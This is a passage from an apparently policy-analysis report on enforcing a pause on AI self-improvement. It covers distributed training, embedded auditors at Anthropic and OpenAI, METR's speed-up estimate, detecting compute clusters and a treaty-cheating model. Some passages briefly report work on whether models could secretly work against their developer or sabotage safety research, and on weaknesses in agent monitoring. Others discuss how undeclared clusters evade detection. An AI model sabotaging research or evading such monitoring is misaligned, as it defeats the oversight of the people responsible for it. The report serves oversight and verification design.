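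### Training spread over the internet

Individuals could also pool their machines, though slow connections between them are the main obstacle. In ordinary training, many chips work on copies or parts of the same model and exchange their results after every step. Typical home connections upload about 60 megabits a second, and Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over such connections would take 5,000 years. Developers reduce the data exchanged by letting each machine do up to several hundred steps between exchanges and by compressing what it sends. This makes the resulting model somewhat worse, and the loss in quality grows with the number of participants. By a simple extrapolation, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a centralized one to produce an equally good model.

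*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, July 2026) reported the clearest demonstration on home equipment. Pluralis Research opened a training run to the public, and 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, took part over 40 days. They trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of text. The system split the model into seven stages and gave each machine one, so no machine needed enough memory for the whole model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For each unit of computing power, the group processed 63% as much text as a central cluster of H100s would have.

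Bigger runs have used better hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion fragments of text. Anyone could join the training, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which Cruz prices at about $50 an hour. The model performs roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Cruz's own project, Orion-100B, linked 48 A100s at five data centres to train a model with 100 billion parameters, but stopped after two days to save money. It processed 9,000 fragments a second, so training on two trillion, a reasonable amount for a model of that size, would have taken seven years.

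The rule of six operations per parameter per fragment gives the approximate size of these runs. The last column compares them with Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The table also includes INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run.

| Run | Typical or minimum hardware per participant | Total FLOP | Size relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Eight B200s | 5×10²³ | 1/1,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Eight H100s | 6×10²² | 1/8,000 |
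| Pluralis-8B | A consumer card | 2.6×10²² | 1/19,000 |
| Orion-100B (unfinished) | One A100 | 7×10²⁰ | 1/760,000 |

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, because their organisers would have to recruit an enormous amount of hardware. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, could at its peak have performed about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total but 20 times the draft treaty's absolute limit, so a popular enough project could break the treaty with far less compute than a frontier run uses.

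The Pluralis-8B training run used 2.6×10²² FLOP and would have needed written approval under the draft treaty, but a participant with one consumer card would have been far below the 16-chip limit. Inspectors who looked only for large clusters would have missed the run. They could still have found it because it was public and depended on a service that Pluralis operated to admit new machines. A group training in secret would have to recruit hundreds of strangers without attracting attention, or buy the cards itself.

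Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, is easier to spread across many machines than the initial training. Most of the work is generating attempts, which each machine can do separately. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. In Pluralis Research's *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Apple computers generate the attempts because their memory can hold larger models than a consumer graphics card can. A private group can therefore start from an open-weight model and skip the initial training, which is the most expensive stage. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro in much the same way, by giving its predecessor a large amount of further training, though with far more hardware than volunteers have gathered.

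### What a private person can do now

A private person with one good graphics card can carry out the first three steps of the loop on a small scale. An agent can propose ideas, write the code and test it on models with millions of parameters, or somewhat more if the owner accepts longer runs. A rented agent will be better than one run on the owner's card. The same person can also improve the agent's software and further train a small open-weight model for particular tasks.

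The fourth step, training a more capable successor to the best current models, takes many thousands of times more computing power than a private person has, and pooling machines over the internet hasn't come close to supplying it. A private person also can't check whether an idea that worked on a tiny model would work on a large one. People working at home can therefore complete the self-improvement loop only for models far behind the frontier, unless somebody with a data centre uses their results.

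This makes the case for monitoring homes weak at present. During a pause, a discovery made on a home computer would be dangerous mainly if a large undeclared cluster or a lab in another country used it, and inspectors could look for those instead. The case for monitoring small companies with a few servers is stronger, because they can run the best open-weight models as research agents and test ideas on models with billions of parameters, where more of the gains that matter at the frontier would start to appear.

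## What auditors inside AI companies can and cannot verify

At the frontier, only a company with many thousands of chips can complete the self-improvement loop, so a government might try to enforce a pause by inspecting a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone. The inspectors would be embedded auditors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Khanna's bill and at least one of the California bills would require them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let some in, but to assess the risks of AI models, not to enforce a limit on research.

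Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a pre-release test could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Testing this late would be even less useful for enforcing a pause, because the forbidden work would already be done.

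### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team has six members, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The members have company computers, office space, and roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, so they can see how the company trains its models and whether its safeguards work. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, unless someone explicitly approves, the architecture of its models.

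Anthropic can't block METR from publishing. It can demand that METR remove information in categories defined in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights, and those on the most limited terms need the company's approval to publish anything.

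Donations fund METR, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic is discussing with METR and other nonprofits how to try out some embedded evaluation at the nonprofits' own expense. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for similar work. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic would in the long run prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or government, but neither source exists yet.

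Even limited inside information can change an evaluator's mind. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They also concluded, from passages missing from the public version, that the risk of models sabotaging safety research was higher, and the company's monitoring weaker, than outsiders would have thought.

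### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. The programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, is narrower. Each of four organisations gets an assignment and the access that OpenAI thinks it needs:

| Organisation | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
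| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring systems | Versions of the model saved during that run, and records of its behaviour |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own software |

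In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Many of the safety researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also thought it fell far short. None of the four assignments covers how much of OpenAI's research its models do, so the assessors couldn't tell a regulator whether the company was obeying a limit on self-improvement.

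OpenAI provides the computing for Apollo's tests. Donors fund METR. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Inspectors are in an awkward position if the company they inspect might soon buy their employer, even if everyone behaves well.

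Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but under a pause, a company could use it to finish a forbidden experiment and return to compliance before the finding was published.

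### METR's measurement of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an audit of self-improvement. It aimed to determine how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal benchmark results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

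The main evidence is an index that combines a model's benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR settled on an estimate of 2, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

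METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so an inspector who tracked only training compute would have seen nothing unusual. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. If that is right, and the contributions add up, then without AI Anthropic would still be working at 1.2 times its old pace. A perfectly enforced ban on using AI in research would then make the company about 40% slower than it is now. The slowdown might be greater at first, because researchers have come to rely on these tools.

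AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". Newsom's recommendations define self-improvement narrowly, as a model designing its successor without human input. Under that definition, Anthropic might have doubled its speed and still have no self-improvement to report. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

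These figures are too imprecise for a legal limit. Suppose a law allowed companies to go no faster than 1.5 times their old pace. Anthropic would be over the limit by the 1.9 estimate but under it by the 1.4 estimate, so it would have a good case that it had complied. The measurement also comes late, because scores rise only after a company has built a better model. In addition, scores on many of the benchmarks are already close to the maximum. The measurement would be more useful as a warning that officials should look at the research itself.

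### What the auditors saw and the public didn't

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment it could redact anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than the one in the terms it announced in October. METR published a table of what it had to leave out, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

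Confidentiality might not matter much for a domestic pause, because a regulator could read the full report in private, as bank supervisors do. It would be a serious problem for an international pause. A Chinese company that had agreed to stop if Anthropic stopped would want to see evidence that Anthropic had done so, but the evidence that would convince it is also what Anthropic most wants to keep from it.

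The auditors could also compare Anthropic's public report with its private one. The public report, released in August, put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate of just under two, described as more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement wasn't false, but it would have given readers a more reassuring impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

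Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. It did so midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Becker's bill would have evaluators verify that division every month. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a company under a legal cap couldn't be allowed to drop the check.

### What enforcing a limit would take

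An auditor enforcing a limit on self-improvement would have to reconstruct what a company's chips did and who decided that they should do it. Present auditors have some of the means:

| What the auditor needs | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute logs | Show which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long | METR saw training compute at Anthropic but didn't verify how the company divides it |
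| Job labels | Show which jobs count towards the limit | No common definitions exist |
| Code history and research plans | Show whether a person or an AI system designed an experiment | METR has broad access to Anthropic's internal systems; OpenAI grants access by assignment |
| Interviews | Explain gaps and contradictions | Both companies allow them; OpenAI limits what assessors may publish from them |
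| Authority to halt work | Stop a violation | None |

The weakest part of an audit would be the labels a company uses to describe AI's role in its research. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic published figures in September saying that AI "leads" 26% of its research and development and carries out none of it fully autonomously. An auditor would have to decide whether to accept what the company counts as leading.

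Once there are definitions, auditors could check the labels on a random sample of jobs. If a lab has mislabelled 1% of its jobs, an auditor who examines 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. At an hour a job, six people could do that in little more than a week. But if only one job in a thousand has a false label, a sample of 300 would include one about a quarter of the time, and the team would need 3,000 jobs and about three months to be 95% sure of finding one. If auditors examined every large job and sampled only the small ones, they would probably catch a company that relabelled its research wholesale. They could still easily miss a few small experiments, which might be enough for a discovery like the Transformer.

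Sampling also can't find a job that was never logged. To detect one, auditors need an independent total of the computing time available. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the logs account for 60 million, the company has to explain the other 12 million as repairs or idle time, and electricity records would help show whether the chips were idle. METR staff have found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, so auditors shouldn't assume that a company's records are complete.

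Auditors at the two companies cannot order anyone to stop, but their criticism has some effect. In May METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February risk report, the second covering the changes METR expected the company to make. But METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Auditors enforcing a pause would need a legal right to be there and the backing of an agency that could suspend a training run while it investigated.

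### Lessons from nuclear plants and banks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually two or more at each site. Operators must give them an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors report to the commission, which can fine the operator or order it to shut the plant down. They normally have to leave a site within seven years, so that they don't get too friendly with the people they inspect.

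Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while inspectors were on site. The commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner's finances had influenced the decision. An AI regulator would feel the same pressure, probably more strongly, if each week of delay threatened a company's lead.

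Anthropic compares auditors inside AI companies to bank examiners. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keep examiners at the largest banks. The examiners can inspect nearly all records and question staff, and their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. Lead examiners usually rotate to another bank after about five years. Yet in 2012 traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost more than $6 billion on one portfolio. The examiners' access didn't help because they didn't know what to ask for. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had told them very little about the portfolio.

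Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were too close to the firms they supervised. A review that the bank commissioned in 2009 warned that they deferred too much to those firms. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to press the firm, including over a deal that one of them called "legal but shady". The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 but denied that her findings were the reason.

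Rotation would be harder in AI, where few people have the expertise and the companies want to hire them. During METR's assessment, one team member was discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A waiting period before an auditor could join an audited company would help, but it would put off some good candidates. The older systems offer a better model for funding, because banks and nuclear operators pay fees to the agency that employs the inspectors and so can't punish a harsh inspector by cancelling a contract. Congress could finance AI auditors the same way.

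### Employees and trade secrets

The companies' staff lose the most privacy under this arrangement. An auditor who reads research plans and internal messages to find out who designed an experiment will also learn who is struggling at work and who dislikes their manager. American employers can generally read messages on company systems, and employees usually accept this when they join. European law gives employees more protection. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages on a work account without properly warning him. The European Convention on Human Rights, which the court applied, also covers Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

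Auditors could do much of their work without names. Compute logs could identify each researcher by a number, and auditors could ask for the name only if a job's label didn't match its code. Interviews are more delicate. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule keeps rumours out of a public report, but somebody who revealed a hidden experiment would depend on the employer to confirm it. The request for confirmation might also show who had talked. Under a pause, employees would need a confidential way to report to the regulator.

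Companies reasonably fear leaks, because evaluators such as METR also work with their rivals. Anthropic binds the METR team by contract and keeps the rest of METR's staff away from its work. For the same reason, it withholds its model architecture, which it says carries a high risk of leaking and usually matters little for assessing risk. But architecture would matter a great deal for enforcing a pause, because a better one is among the main things that self-improving AI might produce. Auditors would have to see it, and the law would have to punish leaks severely. Banking offers a precedent, since federal law makes it a crime for an examiner to disclose the names of a bank's borrowers without permission.

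### Work outside the audited companies

Auditors inside these companies cannot verify whether undeclared work is happening elsewhere. They might find a payment to a contractor who was running experiments for the company, or notice that a whole research team had left for an unknown start-up, but they would have no right to investigate either lead outside the company. They would have no leads to a developer with no connection to the audited firms.

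Auditors inside all five of the largest AI developers would see less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves a large gap. Most owners of the rest have nothing to hide, but an auditor at Anthropic can't distinguish them from an owner who is training a forbidden model. To tell the difference, governments would have to find these owners' computing clusters.

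## How small a cluster can be found, and how long that is enough

Inspectors could monitor the largest data centres fairly easily, because everybody can see them. But algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to improve AI, so a pause that began with inspections of a few hundred large buildings could end with searches of private homes. How soon that might happen depends on the smallest cluster inspectors can find and how quickly the computing power needed falls.

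### What inspectors can find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) looked for the cluster size at which enforcement fails. They divide enforcement into three problems: stopping the owners of monitored chips from doing banned work, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the first two to stay manageable even if the law covers very small clusters. In the worst case, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Enforcement is weakest against undeclared chips, because smaller clusters leave fewer traces.

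Sales records and company accounts are a good start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts in H100-equivalents. Chinese companies own about 1.1 million of the remainder, and smaller companies and unknown owners have about 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. Some of those may be in China, since the Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites a very uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 were smuggled in 2024.

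Investigators may know who owns a cluster without knowing which building it is in. The facilities Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of total AI computing power, although it was looking only for large ones.

Satellites can help find the rest, down to a certain size. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its owner has to remove the heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs to cover only about 2,000 square metres. Just 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a row of them on a small building is conspicuous. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and nothing about its exterior is distinctive, even in the more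 detailed photographs taken from aircraft.

Electricity records also reveal large sites more easily than small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to visit. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts, which would not stand out among the millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States.

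The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it rests on a single piece of open research, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about sites between 3 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller clusters than outside researchers can. However, these results apply only to owners who aren't trying to hide their clusters. If owners do try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They also exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, so they leave open whether anyone could monitor home computers.

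In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a banned training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a smaller cluster can do the same work over a longer time, so enforceability depends largely on the legal limit. Two of the proposals they compare would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s more than three years at full speed. Satellites could probably do most of the enforcement of that limit today. They couldn't do the same for the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose limit is a thousand times lower, because 1,000 H100s could exceed it in 12 days.

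### How quickly the requirement falls

The draft treaty's commentary assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which means it halves every seven and a half months. Epoch AI takes this figure from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models. With newer data, their 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, a guess of fourfold by Amodei and a finding of threefold from a study of open models.

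Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct comparison of models in which the yearly reduction ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but describes the method as "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its figure by weighting some capability levels more heavily than others.

Studies differ partly because some measure how little compute a developer needs to match a capability that somebody else has already reached. A latecomer can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Existing models would still be available to distill during a pause, so the higher estimates may be right for a developer trying to copy them.

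The table below starts from a capability that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. It shows how long it would take before a smaller cluster could produce the same capability in a training run of the same length. In the last column, progress is twice as fast, so the requirement falls ninefold a year, close to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold.

| Cluster that would be enough (H100-equivalents) | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls ninefold a year |
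|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 16 | 8.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 | 10.5 years | 5.2 years |

On the slower schedule, satellites are enough for about two years. Investigators would then depend on sales records, chip registers and informers. After eight years, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty could do the work, and two and a half years later a single chip could. On the faster schedule, all of this takes half as long.

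A bigger project would take longer to shrink. The world's largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. If that trend has held, the largest site now has about 1.4 million, and a capability that needs all of them would reach each row of the threefold column about 2.4 years later.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins, provided that every new chip then goes to a monitored site. But that search would cover only clusters that are dangerous at the time. An undeclared cluster of 1,000 chips might be no threat at first, but if software efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could do what takes 100,000 now after 4.2 years. Investigators would then have to search for clusters they had reasonably ignored the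 first time.

Satellites would become even less useful if owners could also get new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by about 1.6× a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold about ten times as much computing power after five years while looking the same from above.

### The same calculation for one graphics card

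Suppose that a home computer's graphics card can sustain 8×10¹³ operations a second, about a twelfth of an H100's full speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft treaty would ever allow, would take it

10²⁴ ÷ (8×10¹³) = 1.25×10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 400 years. After five years of threefold progress, an equally capable model would need 3⁵ = 243 times less compute, and the card could train it in 20 months. After six years it would need six and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, the card would reach those times after two and a half years and three years. After five years it would need only two and a half days.

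Training Grok 4, one of today's largest models, would take the same card nearly 200,000 years. Threefold yearly progress would have to continue for 11 years, or ninefold for five and a half, before the card could do it in one year. This calculation overstates the wait by assuming that cards don't improve, but it also ignores the card's small memory, which could prevent the run altogether.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that governments could no longer control AI by controlling compute if one consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. But they might have to monitor small clusters long before then, because a frontier model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. If a company released a model that could do AI research by itself, inspectors would need to look for clusters of that size straight away. Governments also could not confirm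 that everybody had deleted the model, so Barnett and the others who drafted the treaty want the limits in place before anyone trains one.

### Reasons to doubt the calculation

Both calculations assume that small machines benefit fully from every improvement. They may not, because some of the most important gains grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* can account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, after five years of progress, the graphics card would still need nearly 50 years to finish its run, and a job that needs 100,000 chips would take about two decades to shrink to 16. The true rate is probably higher, because the estimate excludes gains from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason before they answer.

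Progress might also slow during a pause, since a cap on training runs would hold back any gains that depend on larger runs. However, Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks this was probably due to better data. Limits on chips wouldn't stop people from preparing better data. AI systems that do research could also speed up progress. If a doubling like the one METR measured at Anthropic applied equally to efficiency, it would turn the threefold rate into the ninefold one. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

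The calculation also tracks a fixed level of capability, which might be less dangerous by the time it reaches private machines. If a pause froze AI at today's level, somebody who spent 20 months training a model that others could already rent would gain little. The danger comes from the first system beyond that level, and nobody knows how much compute it would take. If it took ten times as much as the table assumes, each threefold date would come 2.1 years later. Distillation would also help less, because there would be no better model to learn from.

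People could use the time to strengthen their defences. There is a little evidence that defences are holding against current models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable rise in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But that is a short period, and a poll of the public would probably miss an attack on a power company. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may get a new capability before defenders are ready.

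The argument from defences is reasonable for hacking, where people can repair known weaknesses. It is much weaker for self-improvement, because a home-built system that can produce a better successor won't stay at the level everyone has prepared for.

### How long two governments would keep to a pause

An agreement between governments to pause could also collapse long before home computers mattered. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop research on more capable AI but continue to add chips. If the follower secretly broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of the pause, it would have more chips and need only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond the longer the pause lasts, even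 though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating unattractive, but cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. Gan gives mutual restraint a value of 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1. If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of m a month, and a cheater needs w months to catch up, they have a probability of 1 − e^(−mw) of catching it in time. A country that is caught ends up in the open race. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

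m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)] ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w.

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring that makes m discoveries a month costs it 27m. Neither will therefore accept monitoring that makes more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. Monitoring can both deter cheating and be worth its cost only while the cheater needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. In this example, the cheater needs less time than that after month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating then, but it would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

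| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart its own research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
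| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

Halving the cost of monitoring helps so much because the countries can then do twice as much of it for the same total cost, and that is enough until the catch-up time falls to about three and a half months. The example stops at month 31.8 for a different reason. By then, a cheater would need more time to catch up than is left in the planned 36-month pause. The last row is discouraging for an agreement between close rivals, although even they could begin one if monitoring cost half as much.

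Gan chose the values for illustration, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. The date depends most on the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring. Gan's assumed doubling time of six months may be too pessimistic, because Epoch AI found in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. An agreement that limited chip production would slow the growth further.

The model's assumptions about monitoring are more optimistic. Inspectors who do just enough to deter cheating in the model would have only about a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. A government that feared extinction would want much better odds, which would cost more. Gan also keeps the cost of monitoring constant throughout the pause. If smaller clusters became sufficient for dangerous work, inspectors would have more places to search and less evidence to guide them, so the cost would probably rise.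 By Gan's formula, a 25% increase by month 12 would be enough to end cooperation then. For a pause to last five years, as Plan A intends, monitoring would probably have to become cheaper even as clusters became harder to find.

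## What each method of monitoring compute reveals about its users

Gan's model treats the cost of monitoring as a single number. Part of the real cost is lost privacy, and who loses it depends on the method. A government could ask a dozen companies to fill in a form every three months, or put inspection software on every gaming computer. Most proposals fall between these two.

### Reports from developers and cluster owners

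Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP to the Commerce Department, along with how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster that powerful needs about 100,000 H100 chips, as many as the world's largest AI data centre had almost a year later, so hardly anybody had one to report.

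In September 2024 the department proposed to collect these reports every quarter, along with companies' plans for the next six months. Officials could send follow-up questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

Since August 2025, Europe has similarly required a developer whose general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP to notify the European Commission within two weeks, and to keep records of the compute, time and energy that training took. In California, a law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Neither law requires anyone to report clusters. Becker's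 bill would also require monthly figures on how companies divide their compute.

Officials learn a good deal about a few companies' business from such reports, and almost nothing about private people. More people would have to report if the thresholds fell. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. That would keep the rule up to date, but universities and small firms might have to report within a few years.

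A company that intends to break a pause can leave the run out of its report on compute use. Of the eight plans for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include such reports, and all five also include a registry of where the chips are. A legislature could require reports from everyone with a powerful graphics card, but without a way to check them, it would mostly collect the names of gamers who obey the law.

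### Customer checks at cloud companies

Know-your-customer rules affect more people, because there are far more cloud customers than frontier developers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep their names, addresses, sources of payment, phone numbers, and email and internet addresses. The companies would also have told the department when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Americans would have had to identify themselves too, because a provider can't know that a customer is American without checking. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order.

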